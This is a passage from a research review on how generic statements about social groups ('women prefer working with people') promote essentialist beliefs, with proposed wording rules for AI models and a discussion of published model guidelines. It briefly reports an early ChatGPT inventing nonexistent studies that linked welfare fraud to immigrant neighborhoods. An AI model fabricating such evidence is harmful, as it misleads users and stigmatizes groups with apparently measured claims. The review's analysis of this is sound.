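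The detailed responses contained more statistics, more citations and more separate facts, so the study can't isolate the effect of a percentage. It does raise the possibility that quantified wording might make readers more convinced that a difference exists, even as it gives them a more accurate idea of its size. "In one survey, 60% of women and 45% of men preferred working with people" looks better supported than "women prefer working with people". An experiment on essentialism should measure both how strongly readers believe in a difference and how large they think it is.

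#### Wordings and labels

Such an experiment would give everyone the same facts and vary only how the reply expresses them. For an invented group, the replies could be:

| Wording | Reply |
|---|---|
| Generic | "Zarpies prefer working with people to working with machines." |
| Quantified | "60% of Zarpies prefer working with people to working with machines." |
| Specific | Short statements about ten named Zarpies, six of whom prefer working with people |

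Using ten individuals keeps the specific reply from conveying much less information than the other two, but it also makes it longer. The researchers could add neutral sentences to the other replies to match its length. Another group that read nothing about Zarpies' preferences would provide a baseline.

In each wording group, half of the participants would see a label saying that an AI assistant wrote the reply, and half would see one saying that a human did. If the human is described as an expert on Zarpies, the labels will differ in expertise as well as in whether the writer is human, so they should describe equally good access to information. Participants should also rate how much the writer knows. The tone has to be the same in every reply, since the visitor in the study by Stephenson and colleagues both knew less and sounded less sure.

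Researchers should fix the text in advance, because in a free conversation the model might use generics in the quantified version or add an explanation that favors biology. Fixed text is less realistic, which matters because Jones and colleagues found that conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the model's answer. Researchers could later put the wording into live conversations, using a design like that of *Just the Facts* (2026). That study of conversations about conspiracy theories removes or changes one component at a time, such as the evidence, the length of the replies or the dialogue itself.

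#### Groups, questions and timing

The same replies should cover both real and invented groups, since structural explanations affected the two differently in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues. Women and men would be an obvious choice, along with a real group that few participants know. If wording matters for the invented Zarpies and the little-known group but not for women, familiarity is the likely reason. When the replies describe real groups, the facts they state must be true, and the researchers should tell participants at the end how the wording varied.

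The questions would cover both strands of essentialism. Participants would also estimate how common the preference is and say what they think causes it. Asking about a group the reply left out would test for the effect Moty and Rhodes found.

Participants would answer once immediately and again about a month later, when they would also say where they had read the information. If a human label made generics more influential on the first day but not a month later, participants had probably forgotten who was speaking.

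#### How many people it would need

The first study by Stephenson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large the effect of wording might be. It compared generic and specific statements about an invented group and found an odds ratio of 2.2, which is about 0.4 standard deviations by a standard conversion. Quantified statements are closer to generics than specific statements are, and people already know a lot about women, so an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a more cautious target.

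To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For a d of 0.2, this comes to about 390 people per group. That is enough to compare generic with quantified wording under one label, but not to test whether the effect of wording differs between AI and human writers. This test compares two differences, so random error comes from four averages instead of two, and the number needed per group doubles to about 780.

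Three wordings and two labels make six conditions, which require about 4,700 people at 780 per condition. If each person reads about only one type of group, real or invented, the total doubles to about 9,400. Having everyone read about both types would avoid the doubling, but the first reply could influence how people respond to the second. If a quarter of participants don't return after a month, the researchers must recruit about 1,050 people per condition to end up with 780.

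Even 780 people per group might be too few. An experiment of that size could detect the difference between an effect of 0.2 for human writers and no effect for an AI. If the AI's effect were half as large as the human writers', the difference would be only 0.1, and detecting it would take more than 3,000 people per group. A team with less money would do better to drop the human label and compare wordings only in replies that participants know are from an assistant. That would take about 390 people per wording, fewer in total than the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, and would address the more practical question of which sentence an assistant should write.

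## Which rewordings reduce essentialist inferences

An assistant could replace "women prefer working with people" with, for example, a percentage, a sentence about one woman, or an explanation of how schools treat girls. Researchers have tested most such substitutes on adults or children, but seldom in chatbot text. Some studies measured essentialism, while others measured only what people remembered or which reply they preferred.

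### Adding a quantifier

A quantifier helps only if readers remember it, and people tend to misremember quantified statements as generics. Earlier work, including a 2012 study by Leslie and Gelman, found that adults tended to make this error with broad quantifiers such as "all" and "most" but not with "some".

*Remembering Generalizations* (2026), a conference abstract, reports a study of when people forget the quantifier in a statement. The researchers had 1,189 adults listen to 16 statements about Zarpies in one of five wordings: generic, "all", "most", "some" or specific. They also heard 16 filler statements in the other wordings. Some participants recalled the Zarpie statements a few minutes later and again after a week, and others only after a week.

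The researchers found that participants did not turn significantly more statements into generics after a week than after a few minutes, although gradual forgetting of quantifiers would have produced an increase. The two sessions agreed on 4,470 of 4,860 trials, or 92%. In 615 trials, participants recalled a quantified statement as a generic in the first session, and they never recovered the quantifier a week later. If the trials were spread evenly over the five wordings, those 615 were about one in five of the quantified statements. The bias toward recalling statements as generics also appeared for "some", contrary to the earlier findings.

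The researchers conclude that people who make this error store a generic as soon as they hear the sentence. The agreement between sessions is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because people may have remembered their first answers. But participants who took only the later test had no earlier answers to remember, and they showed a bias of about the same size. This makes it less likely that the advantage of quantified wording fades within a week, although some readers may never benefit from it. The experiment tested only memory, so it did not measure essentialism directly.

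Young children turn quantified statements into generics much more often than adults do, which is one reason Rhodes and colleagues doubt that "many" or "most" would be good substitutes for generics. Children may be less likely to do this with exact numbers they understand. In a study of 74 three-year-olds, those who didn't yet know what "five" means often recalled a sentence about five giraffes as one about giraffes in general, while those who did know usually kept the number. This gives some weak support for wording like "60% of women", but a percentage is harder to understand than five, and a reader may remember that women and men differ but not by how much.

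Percentages also leave the cause open. In *When Generic Language does not Promote Psychological Essentialism*, Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo consider the suggestion that people should answer "Muslims are terrorists" by asking what percentage of Muslims commit terrorist acts. They think this may work well for a striking but very rare feature. It works less well for a fairly common one, such as leaving the workforce after having children, which women do more often than men. The accurate figure then confirms the pattern but leaves the reader to explain it.

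### Correcting a generic

If a user writes a generic, such as "women dislike machines", the assistant could reply "No, they don't", but "they" still refers to women in general. Both then treat women as a category with general truths to discover, and disagree only about what those truths are. This may be why children who heard two speakers disagree about Zarpies essentialized Zarpies more when one speaker flatly denied the other's generic than when one corrected it to "this Zarpie". Vasilyeva and colleagues point out that a denial can also discredit the speaker if the feature is in fact common.

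Other corrections change whom the sentence is about. A parent who hears "girls like pink" could narrow the claim to one child ("this girl likes pink") or widen it to a larger category ("kids like pink"). Two preregistered studies with 497 children aged four to seven tested such corrections, the first with invented kinds of people and animals and the second with gender.

Narrowing a generic to one individual made children less inclined to think that the category explained what its members would be like. Only widening, which the researchers tried just in the gender study, reduced children's endorsement of norms for how girls and boys should behave. Neither correction changed beliefs about whether features are inherited, and the effects on how far children generalized were mixed. The corrections therefore seem to weaken parts of the kind strand of essentialism but not belief in an inner cause.

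"Kids like pink" is still a generic, but it gives a child no reason to distinguish girls from boys. If an assistant broadened its answer in the same way, to "Students like working with people", it would omit the difference the user asked about, and the claim would be untrue of most of the men in the engineering survey.

### Contradicting the stereotype

Another natural response to a stereotype is to contradict it, as in "girls are as good as boys at math". Chestnut and Markman (2018), in *Girls Are as Good as Boys at Math*, suspected that this sentence implies that boys have more natural talent. People comparing two things tend to put the more typical or prominent one second, as the standard, so "zebras are like horses" sounds better than "horses are like zebras". In a sentence about ability, the standard is presumably the group known for that ability.

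In the first experiment, 512 American adults read a short summary of real research that had found no gender gap in math, based on the test scores of about seven million students. The summary stated the equality three times, with different wording for each group of 128 people. Another 128 read nothing. Participants then said either which gender is naturally more skilled at math or which has to work harder to be good at it. A second experiment, with 640 new participants, did the same for verbal ability, where the stereotype favors girls.

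The table shows the share of participants who credited the stereotyped gender with more natural ability or with needing less effort.

| Wording of the summary | Math, favoring boys | Verbal ability, favoring girls |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 67% | 80% |
| Girls do as well as boys | 71% | 62% |
| Boys do as well as girls | 32% | 86% |
| Girls and boys do equally well | 52% | 63% |
| Boys and girls do equally well | 53% | 70% |

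Reading about equality did not reduce the stereotype when the stereotyped gender was the standard. Reversing the order reduced the stereotype for verbal ability and overturned it for math, with most people favoring girls. Putting both genders in the subject reduced the stereotype without reversing it, and their order made little difference.

Participants had to pick a gender, and people with no opinion would split about evenly, so the 52% doesn't mean that half of them thought boys were more talented. Participants also weren't very sure of their answers on math. When Chestnut and Markman weighted each answer by the participant's confidence, the "equally well" summaries no longer differed significantly from no summary for math, though they still did for verbal ability. The contrast between "girls do as well as boys" and "boys do as well as girls" remained large for both subjects.

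This experiment is unusually relevant to assistants because adults read about real groups and answered direct questions about inborn ability. Its results can't be due to generics as such, since "girls and boys do equally well at math" is also a generic. An assistant could avoid the problem by changing a few words.

People are unlikely to notice the problem by reading an answer. In a third experiment, 384 adults rated whether a sentence was biased against the gender it mentioned first, from -100 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely yes). "Girls do just as well as boys at math" and its reverse averaged -44, closer to the -71 for "equally well" than to the 55 for sentences that openly called one gender worse. The people who compare a model's answers during training would probably not object to "as good as".

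The wording can also create a stereotype where none existed. *Saying that girls are "just as good" as boys at maths* (Young, 2021) describes a follow-up in which 288 adults read about made-up abilities such as "trewting", and 337 children aged 7 to 11 heard about activities such as whistling and hopping on one foot. Both groups tended to think the gender named as the standard was naturally better. The wording "equally good" gave neither gender an advantage. Readers don't always accept a stereotype they infer, but the adults had no earlier opinion about trewting that might have led them to reject it.

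#### Parents who contradict stereotypes

"Girls are good at soccer too" avoids naming boys as the standard, but it is still a generic about girls. Among the families recorded for *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, parents who used more generics of this sort had children who were more essentialist. The researchers suggest praising an individual instead, as in "That girl is great at soccer!"

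This correlation can't show that the generics caused the children's beliefs, because nobody assigned the parents a way of speaking. For counter-stereotypic generics, the children's beliefs could even influence what the parents say. If a child says that girls can't play soccer, a parent might reply that girls play soccer too. Essentialist children would then hear more counter-stereotypic generics because their parents were trying to correct them.

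Rhodes and colleagues add that children's essentialism was predicted by the share of their parents' references to gender that were generic, but not by how often their parents mentioned gender. This makes it less likely that talking about gender is harmful in itself. They also report that children of parents who used a larger share of specific labels were less essentialist, but this is hardly separate evidence, because if 60% of a parent's references to gender are generic, at most 40% can be specific.

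### Giving a structural explanation

The rewordings so far don't include a cause for the group's traits. Vasilyeva and colleagues kept the generic wording and added a cause. They told 223 children aged three to eight about two invented groups, the Zarpies and the Lollies. Zarpies talk loudly, look up as they walk and sleep in tall trees, while Lollies talk quietly, look down and sleep in caves. Some children heard this in generics and others in specific statements. A third set of children heard the generics and also learned that Zarpies live among giants and Lollies among elves, so Zarpies look up to spot the giants and Lollies look down to avoid stepping on the elves.

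The researchers measured three things:

- **Explanations.** Children said why Zarpies do something new, such as painting stripes on their hair. Those who knew about the giants and elves were much less likely to cite what Zarpies are like or what they enjoy. Compared with plain generics, the odds of such an answer were 73% lower among three- to five-year-olds and 93% lower among six- to eight-year-olds.
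- **Inheritance.** A Lollie mother in Lollieland raised a baby born to a Zarpie, or the other way round. Children who knew about the giants and elves less often expected the baby to take after its birth mother.
- **Generalization.** Children generalized a new feature from one Zarpie to others more after generics than after specific statements, whether or not they knew about the giants.

The structural explanation therefore weakened belief in an inner cause, but participants still saw the Zarpies as a kind. Vasilyeva and colleagues argue that generalization isn't a clear sign of essentialism, because people who all live among giants will have habits in common without sharing an essence.

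However, plain generics and specific statements did not differ on explanations or inheritance, so in this study generics did no harm that the explanation could undo. The explanation lowered essentialist answers below the level for either wording. Children who heard it also had an advantage on the inheritance questions. Two of the four features were looking up or down and speaking loudly or quietly, which the explanation had already attributed to the giants and elves, and the adopted baby grew up in the other group's land. A child could therefore answer correctly by working out whom the baby needed to watch for.

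Benitez and colleagues found no such benefit for children when the book said that others had taught Zarpies their features. Children may find giants easier to grasp as a cause than teaching. Rhodes and colleagues note that even four-year-olds can use outside causes that are simple and visible, but that norms and policies are harder. They also note that children are somewhat more likely than adults to see an unequal arrangement as justified. They recommend having many conversations over time and explicitly stating why the arrangement is unfair. Most structural explanations an assistant would give, such as biased hiring or a lack of paid leave, are the kind that children find harder.

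Among adults, structural explanations have reduced essentialist inferences about invented groups such as the Borunians, but they backfired slightly for real groups in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues.

#### Generics with a limited scope

A structural generic is often true only in one place or period. For example, "Immigrants hold lower-paying jobs" may describe one country under its present laws. In *The Scope of Generic Generalizations*, Ritchie, Curiel and colleagues propose that essentialist and structural generics share a basic meaning, that a pattern is stable and not a coincidence. On their account, the two differ in what explains the pattern and how far it extends. A pattern explained by a group's essence would hold wherever the group lives, while one explained by a country's laws would hold only where those laws apply.

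To test whether listeners allow for such limits, the researchers told 137 children aged four to seven and 63 adults about the Sapers. In most countries, most Sapers wear headbands, but on Zolua island most wear straw hats. Participants then helped a character make a poster about Sapers, either around the world or on the island, and judged whether sentences such as "Sapers wear straw hats" belonged on it.

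Adults accepted the straw hats on the island poster and mostly rejected them on the world poster. Six- and seven-year-olds also distinguished the two, though less sharply. Four- and five-year-olds accepted the straw hats about equally on both posters, although they realized that headbands fitted the world poster better. A parent who says "immigrants hold lower-paying jobs" to criticize a local injustice may therefore lead a young child to think that immigrants hold such jobs everywhere. The experiment didn't measure beliefs about essences, but a pattern that seems to hold everywhere is easier to attribute to an essence.

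Ritchie and colleagues consider three ways to reword generics that might reduce essentialist inferences. They oppose the first, replacing generics with quantified statements, because "All women of color have trouble getting tenure in STEM" is false if there is one exception, and "some" is too weak to suggest a systematic barrier. The second is to state the limits of the generalization, as in "On Zolua island, Sapers wear straw hats." They expect this to be hard to keep up in conversation, and it isn't always clear which limits are right. They prefer the third, describing how the pattern arose, how it differs elsewhere and how it could change. They have not yet tested how any of these affects essentialism.

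Two of these objections apply less to an assistant. It can add "in this survey" to every sentence without getting tired, and when it has the figures, it can be more precise than "all" or "some". But deciding how widely a finding applies is as hard for an assistant as for anyone else. A finding from a survey of students at one university might hold for the whole country or only for that university.

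### Machine-written replies to stereotypes

In an early attempt to automate such corrections, Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, built a system that composed five replies to a stereotype. The system used GPT-3, a model that is now many generations old, to list members of the group for the counterexamples. Each reply began by pointing out that the stereotype was a generalization about the group. For "Scots are drunkards", it could continue in these ways:

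| Strategy | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Widen to people in general | "Lots of people can be drunkards." |
| Apply to another group | "Americans can also be drunkards." |
| Name individual exceptions | A list of famous Scots who are not drunkards |
| Name exceptional subgroups | A list of kinds of Scots who are not drunkards |
| Appeal to tolerance | "All groups of people deserve tolerance." |

Allaway and colleagues applied the system to 227 online posts and the stereotypes they implied. Paid annotators acted as content moderators and picked their first and second choices among the replies. Widening to "lots of people" was the most popular strategy, and the two kinds of counterexample were the least popular. Annotators who agreed with a stereotype liked widening even more and counterexamples even less.

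Factual errors partly undermined GPT-3's counterexamples, including one reply that listed Michael Jackson among Ethiopians. Excluding replies that annotators had marked incorrect didn't change the order of preference, so errors probably weren't the only problem. Allaway and colleagues point to evidence that people treat those who don't fit a stereotype as exceptions and keep the stereotype. The advice to praise one girl's soccer playing calls for caution for the same reason, since a child may decide that she is unusual.

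However, the annotators chose the reply they thought best, and nobody measured whether any reply changed a reader's beliefs. Moderators may like "lots of people can be drunkards" because it sounds fair and won't start an argument. A reader could accept it and still think that Scots drink more than anyone else. The researchers also ran no statistical tests, because they were exploring a range of strategies rather than trying to identify the best one.

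### Ranking the rewordings

The table ranks the rewordings by the strength of the evidence that they reduce essentialist inferences, with 1 as the strongest. Each has a sample reply to the user who asked why so few women become engineers, and the facts in these replies are invented. A dash marks a lack of relevant evidence.

| Rewording | Sample reply | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal footing | "Women and men are equally good at engineering." | 1 | 2 |
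| Specific statement | "Ana, a student in the survey, prefers working with people." | 2 | 1 |
| Structural explanation | "Women prefer working with people because schools steer girls towards caring jobs." | 3 | 3 |
| Quantified statement | "In one survey, 60% of women and 45% of men preferred working with people." | 4 | 5 |
| Stated limits | "Among students at this university, women prefer working with people." | 5 | – |
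| Wider category | "Lots of people prefer working with people." | 6 | 4 |
| Counter-stereotypic generic | "Women like working with machines too." | – | Possibly harmful |
| Flat denial | "Women don't prefer working with people." | – | Worse than narrowing |

For adults, equal footing ranks first because it showed the same pattern in two large experiments on real groups. However, it applies only to comparisons of ability, and the sample reply doesn't explain why there are so few women engineers. More experiments support specific wording, but most of them used invented groups, and Hoicka and colleagues found no effect of generics that specific wording could avoid. For children, a large preregistered experiment and the studies on correcting generics support specific wording, while only the puppet study supports equal footing.

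Structural explanations rank third, ahead of quantified statements, because they have worked for invented groups in both adults and children, but the setback with real groups makes this ranking weak. Quantified statements rank fourth for adults because the two experiments that compared them directly with generics disagree. Stated limits come next because of a related result, in which participants surveyed by Peters and colleagues thought that findings in the past tense applied less widely. The only evidence for widening in adults is the annotators' preferences, but it did reduce children's support for gender norms.

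Only the quantified reply in the table gives the true size of the difference between women and men, so a developer might reasonably choose it despite its rank. An assistant could also follow the percentages with evidence about schools or hiring. Shapira and colleagues attached their structural explanations to generics, so the slight increase they found for real groups may not apply to an explanation that follows exact figures.

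## What guidelines for assistants should say about groups

AI companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI discusses in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A developer who wanted an assistant to write fewer generics about people could add a rule to such a document, but the rule would have to fit with the rest of the document.

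### What the companies have published

OpenAI released the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists five values that now organize the guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and care includes following relevant social norms.

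None of the five values specifically addresses stereotypes or the wording of claims about groups. An assistant could respect them all and still write "women prefer working with people", which is true by the ordinary standard for generics. The value of human agency is more useful to a developer here, because it involves strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A student who overestimates how many women dislike machines is in a worse position to choose a degree.

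Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec contained narrower rules. The February 2025 version, which the AI commentator Mowshowitz examines in detail in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had separate rules on protected groups, fairness, objectivity and uncertainty. In October 2026 OpenAI retired most of the Spec's detailed style guidance (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026), so a rule about plural nouns would go against that change.

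Two other recent changes are relevant to generics. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update to the Spec that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which a question such as "Why are Germans so punctual?" may contain. The notes also describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A bare generic can be too declarative, and a long list of exceptions is full of caveats, so OpenAI was trying to avoid both problems.

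Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgment than on rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the contrast may have widened. The January 2026 version of the constitution comes closest to the problem with generics where it discusses honesty. Claude should not try to create false impressions, even through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature (what a sentence suggests without stating). "Women prefer working with people" could be technically true and still leave a false impression. But this passage is about attempts to mislead, and a model may write generics only because they were common in its training text.

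Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the instructions that its chat products give the model before a conversation starts. The November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 included an instruction to be wary of humor and creative writing based on stereotypes, including stereotypes of majority groups. That covers jokes and stories but not a factual answer about women engineers. In 2025, Google's policy guidelines for its Gemini app covered harmful factual errors and attacks on protected groups. None of these provisions distinguishes a generic from a statement with a number in it.

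### Whether to avoid generics about people

Philosophers have argued about such a rule for human speakers since well before chatbots were common. The main reason for having one comes from Haslanger, who argues that "women are submissive" can mislead even where it is true. The sentence suggests that women are submissive by nature, and if nobody objects, everyone in the conversation treats that as agreed. Someone can build on it by adding that women don't want to be managers. Haslanger therefore thinks people should sometimes refuse to accept a generic even though the facts behind it are correct.

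Chatbots make this problem worse in one respect, since the only person who could object to the assistant's sentence is the user, who asked because they didn't know the answer.

The best reply to Haslanger draws on Noyes and Keil, who argue that some generics, such as "women are underpaid", don't suggest that a trait comes from a group's nature. Haslanger's argument is therefore a good reason to be careful with generics about what people are like, such as their abilities and preferences, but a weak reason to avoid generics about how others treat them.

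In 2017 Leslie proposed the simpler remedy of avoiding generics about people, particularly about racial, ethnic and religious groups. This rule has the advantage that people don't have to judge which generalizations are fair. Prejudice affects that judgment, so a rule that depends on it will fail when people most need it. Prejudice may also affect the judgment of a model that learned from prejudiced text.

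However, Leslie's theory suggests that the remedy would achieve only part of what she wants. If generalizing from individuals to kinds is the mind's default, people will do it without reading a generic. An assistant that summarizes three crimes by immigrants in specific statements could still lead a reader to generalize about immigrants. Leslie could answer that a generic does additional harm because it shows that the speaker has drawn the same conclusion. The strength of that answer depends on how much users care what an assistant seems to think.

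Saul doubts that generics are especially harmful. A rule against generics would allow "many Muslims are violent", which is no better than the generic. The rule would also be less effective than intended if readers remembered quantified statements as generics, as some do.

But a rule against generics can be justified even if some other kinds of sentence are just as bad, as long as generics are worse than what the assistant would write instead. In the engineering example, the assistant would write a pair of percentages, not a vague remark about "many women". Saul's objection is still a good reason for the rule to cover "many women" and "women typically" as well, because a model could otherwise comply by adding one word.

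Ritchie defends some generics outright. "Black people face discrimination" describes an injustice that, in her view, "all" would overstate and "some" would understate. Generics suggest that a pattern is no coincidence, which is correct here.

One reply is that good intentions may not prevent the harm, as the correlation between parents' generics about race and their children's racial bias suggests. Another is that a speaker can describe the injustice with a different grammatical subject. "Employers discriminate against Black applicants" is also a generic, but it attributes the discrimination to the people responsible for it. Researchers could easily test whether readers draw fewer conclusions about Black people from that sentence than from Ritchie's.

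All four philosophers discuss generics that describe traits or injustices, but assistants write other kinds too. Gustafsson (2023), in *Taking truth seriously*, argues that generics vary much more than most theories allow, and that treating them all alike makes it harder to deal with the ones that promote prejudice. For example, "Muslims fast during Ramadan" describes a religious duty, not the percentage of Muslims who fasted last year, and a host deciding when to serve dinner needs to know about the duty.

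### Four options for a chatbot

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that removing bias from models leaves some practical questions unanswered, including when an assistant should use knowledge about groups and how it should express variation within them. Zhu evaluates four ways to handle generics about social groups and concludes that each has significant tradeoffs.

Leslie's proposal to avoid generics about groups could be applied to chatbots. The rule is easy to state and treats all groups the same. But when a user asks whether immigrants earn less, the assistant has to describe the pattern without a generic, and if it has no figures, it may end up saying "some immigrants do".

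**Requiring strong data** would stop an assistant from repeating unsupported stereotypes. It would be most useful for little-known groups, where there is little research and readers have few beliefs of their own to weigh against a generic. But it would also stop the assistant from mentioning real discrimination against these groups that nobody has studied. Strong data also can't fix a misleading sentence. "Women prefer working with people" would be just as misleading if a hundred surveys found the same 15-point difference between women and men.

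Blocking generic generalizations about vulnerable groups focuses on the people whom stereotypes hurt most. Someone must decide which groups are vulnerable in which countries, and whether to include a group that is powerful in one place and persecuted in another. Users could also draw conclusions from the refusals, as participants in Moty and Rhodes's experiments did from silence about the Gorps. A user who gets a direct answer about Germans and a refusal about Roma might conclude that the truth about Roma is too unpleasant to tell.

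**Adding disclaimers** lets the assistant answer every question. But a line such as "every individual is different" is as uninformative as the hedges in Zhu's audit, and readers may learn to skip a sentence they see in every answer.

Zhu proposes permitting generics about social groups when the chatbot also clarifies their scope and their "fungibility", meaning whether the pattern could change. After "Immigrants hold lower-paying jobs", the chatbot might add "in this country, partly because employers don't recognize foreign qualifications, and the gap shrinks where they do". This addition is much more informative than a disclaimer because it makes specific claims that could be false.

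The proposal also requires more knowledge, because an assistant can't say whether a pattern could change without knowing what causes it, and researchers often disagree about causes. Zhu offers three strategies for putting the idea into practice, under the name Interdisciplinary Expert-Driven Counterfactual Dialogue. A counterfactual question asks what would happen if circumstances were different, such as whether immigrants would still earn less if they could use their qualifications. Experts could prepare answers to common counterfactual questions, but not to every question users might ask about every group.

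### Three test questions

A rule for assistants should work for a medical fact, a stereotype and an injustice, so it is useful to try the options on one question of each kind:

- "Is sickle cell disease something Black people get?"
- "Why are Germans so punctual?"
- "Do Black job applicants face discrimination in the United States?"

| Rule | Sickle cell disease | German punctuality | Hiring discrimination |
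|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid generics | Answer needs a figure or becomes vague | Stops the stereotype | Makes a real pattern harder to state |
| Require strong data | Allows the generic | Stops the stereotype | Allows the generic |
| Block for vulnerable groups | Withholds health information | Allows the stereotype | Withholds the answer |
| Add a disclaimer | Adds words without information | Allows the stereotype | May make the pattern sound doubtful |
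| State scope and whether it could change | Adds who else is at risk | Needs facts that may not exist | Adds where and when it was found |

The generic "Black people get sickle cell disease" is medically useful but can mislead. Like "mosquitoes carry malaria", it is true of only a small share of the group. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the disease occurs in about 1 of every 365 Black births in the United States, or less than 0.3%. A reader might also infer that other people don't get it, although it occurs in families from the Mediterranean, the Middle East and India. Stating the generic's scope would correct that inference. The disease is caused by a gene, so a rule that always called for a social explanation would produce a false answer.

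The question about Germans assumes that they are punctual, and an assistant that explains why accepts that assumption, whatever grammar it uses. The useful part of an answer is probably information about customs, such as that people in Germany tend to consider it rude to be late for a business meeting. A traveler can act on that without believing anything about the German character.

Good evidence on hiring comes from experiments in which researchers send employers similar résumés under different names. In one published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks about 9.7% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names about 6.5%. An assistant can report these figures along with the generic, and can add the cities and date in a few words.

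Requiring strong data gives sensible results on all three questions. But it would also allow the bare generic about women's preferences, so a rule must also cover how the assistant expresses the data.

### Where a rule to quantify goes wrong

If guidelines required a number in every claim about a group, assistants would sometimes have to make one up. The hiring experiment, for example, doesn't show what percentage of Black applicants face discrimination, because nobody can tell which of them would have received a call under another name. Three fewer callbacks per hundred applications could mean that a few employers reject nearly all Black applicants or that many employers are slightly biased.

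Models have invented evidence of this kind even without a rule that encourages it. ideas42, a nonprofit that applies behavioral science, asked ChatGPT about "benefit trafficking" in New York City. ChatGPT replied that studies had linked welfare fraud to neighborhoods with high crime and "a large number of illegal immigrants". No such studies existed, and it could not provide references when asked. This was an early version of ChatGPT, and assistants that search the web can now find many real figures. But there may be no good figure for a question like the one about German punctuality. A false statistic about a group is probably worse than a generic, because it looks as though someone has measured the trait.

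The other difficulty is that adding figures and scope to statements about groups makes answers longer. If an answer about a country's customs and politics contains eight such statements of 12 words each, adding 15 words to each one increases their total length from 96 words to 216. A person who wanted a quick overview will read less of the answer or stop asking. Developers are also trying to make replies shorter. Releasebot lists an October 2026 update that made GPT-6's replies more concise for some users.

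An assistant can avoid much of this repetition. If all eight statements come from one survey, it can say once, at the start, who took part. Statements about laws or customs need no figures.

### A draft rule

The following rule is about as narrow as the evidence allows, and it avoids both problems:

> When you state in your own voice that a social group has some trait, ability or preference, give a reliable figure if you have one and say whom it describes. If you don't have one, say what the claim rests on, and don't give a number. Do this whether you write "women", "many women" or "women typically". When two groups are equally able, make both the subject of the sentence. This rule doesn't apply to statements about laws, customs or how others treat a group, or to fiction and quotation.

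For the engineering question, the assistant would report the survey's percentages for women and men, and for sickle cell disease it would report the rate among Black births in the United States. For German punctuality, it would say that the trait is a familiar stereotype and that the assistant has no good figures on it, then describe the customs. It could simply answer "yes" to the question about hiring discrimination and cite the experiment as evidence.

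The main reason for the first sentence of the rule is accuracy. Giving a figure keeps readers from overestimating how many members of a group have the feature, whether or not it also reduces essentialism. So a developer can adopt the rule without deciding whether Noyes and Keil or Rhodes and colleagues are right about essences.

| Part of the rule | Main support | Whom researchers studied |
|---|---|---|
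| Give the figure | Cella and colleagues on implied prevalence | Adults reading about invented groups |
| Say whom it describes | Peters and colleagues on past-tense findings | Adults and two models rating scientific findings |
| Don't supply a number | The false studies that ideas42 reported | One chatbot, with no measure of readers' beliefs |
| Cover "many" and "typically" | Saul's argument, and experiments on implied prevalence | Mostly adults |
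| Make both groups the subject | Chestnut and Markman on math and verbal ability | American adults, with a follow-up that included children |
| Exempt how others treat a group | Noyes and Keil on features and causes | Adults and children |

Apart from the example of false studies, none of this evidence comes from people reading an assistant's replies. Participants read or heard sentences written by experimenters, who usually did not attribute them to an AI. The evidence for stating whom a figure describes is also indirect, because putting a finding in the past tense only hints that it concerns particular people.

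The rule leaves out some proposals because they rest on studies of children or their parents. The clearest example is the research on parents' counter-stereotypic generics, which isn't enough evidence to bar an assistant from telling an adult that women enjoy engineering. Studies of adults also support the recommendation to describe an individual instead of a group, but an assistant can't answer a question about women in general by describing one woman.

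An assistant for young children could reasonably have a stricter rule, since children turn quantified statements into generics more often than adults and may not understand percentages. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec in December 2025, but it is harder to say whether teenagers need a stricter rule about groups, because most of the children in the experiments on wording were under ten.

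The rule also doesn't require the assistant to add a structural explanation. Such explanations backfired slightly for real groups in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. They are also sometimes wrong, as with sickle cell disease. If the user asks for a cause, the assistant's answer should meet the ordinary standards of accuracy.

#### Where the rule would fit

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combined fixed rules with defaults that users or developers could override. The weakest defaults are called guidelines, and Mowshowitz notes that context alone can still override them in the 2026 version. A rule on wording should be a guideline, because a user who wants a one-line summary should be able to get one, and the possible harm from a single generic is too small to justify a rule that nobody can change.

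Since OpenAI has retired most of its style guidance, the rule might work better in the Spec as an example of honesty than as its own section. The example should be difficult. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the Spec's new examples because their answers are obvious and teach the model little about hard cases. An example in which the assistant declines to insult an ethnic group would have the same fault. The survey of women and men would be better, because the generic is arguably true, no one would find it offensive, and the assistant has to notice what the generic leaves out.

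In a document like Anthropic's constitution, the reason for a rule about generics may matter more than the rule itself. The document could explain that a true generic often leads readers to overestimate how many people it fits, and let the model work out what that means for a joke, a medical answer or a travel guide. A model that understood the reason might handle cases that the list of exceptions doesn't cover, but outsiders would find it harder to tell when the model had broken the rule.

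### Measuring compliance

Developers and outside researchers already test models against published guidelines. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes early work on prompts that test each principle. *SpecEval* (2025) turned companies' published rules into test prompts and used models to judge whether the replies complied. It audited 16 models from six developers and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

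A test of the draft rule would need four measures:

- **Use of figures.** The model receives a source with percentages and a question about the group. Researchers count the statements about the group's traits that report the percentages and the sample.
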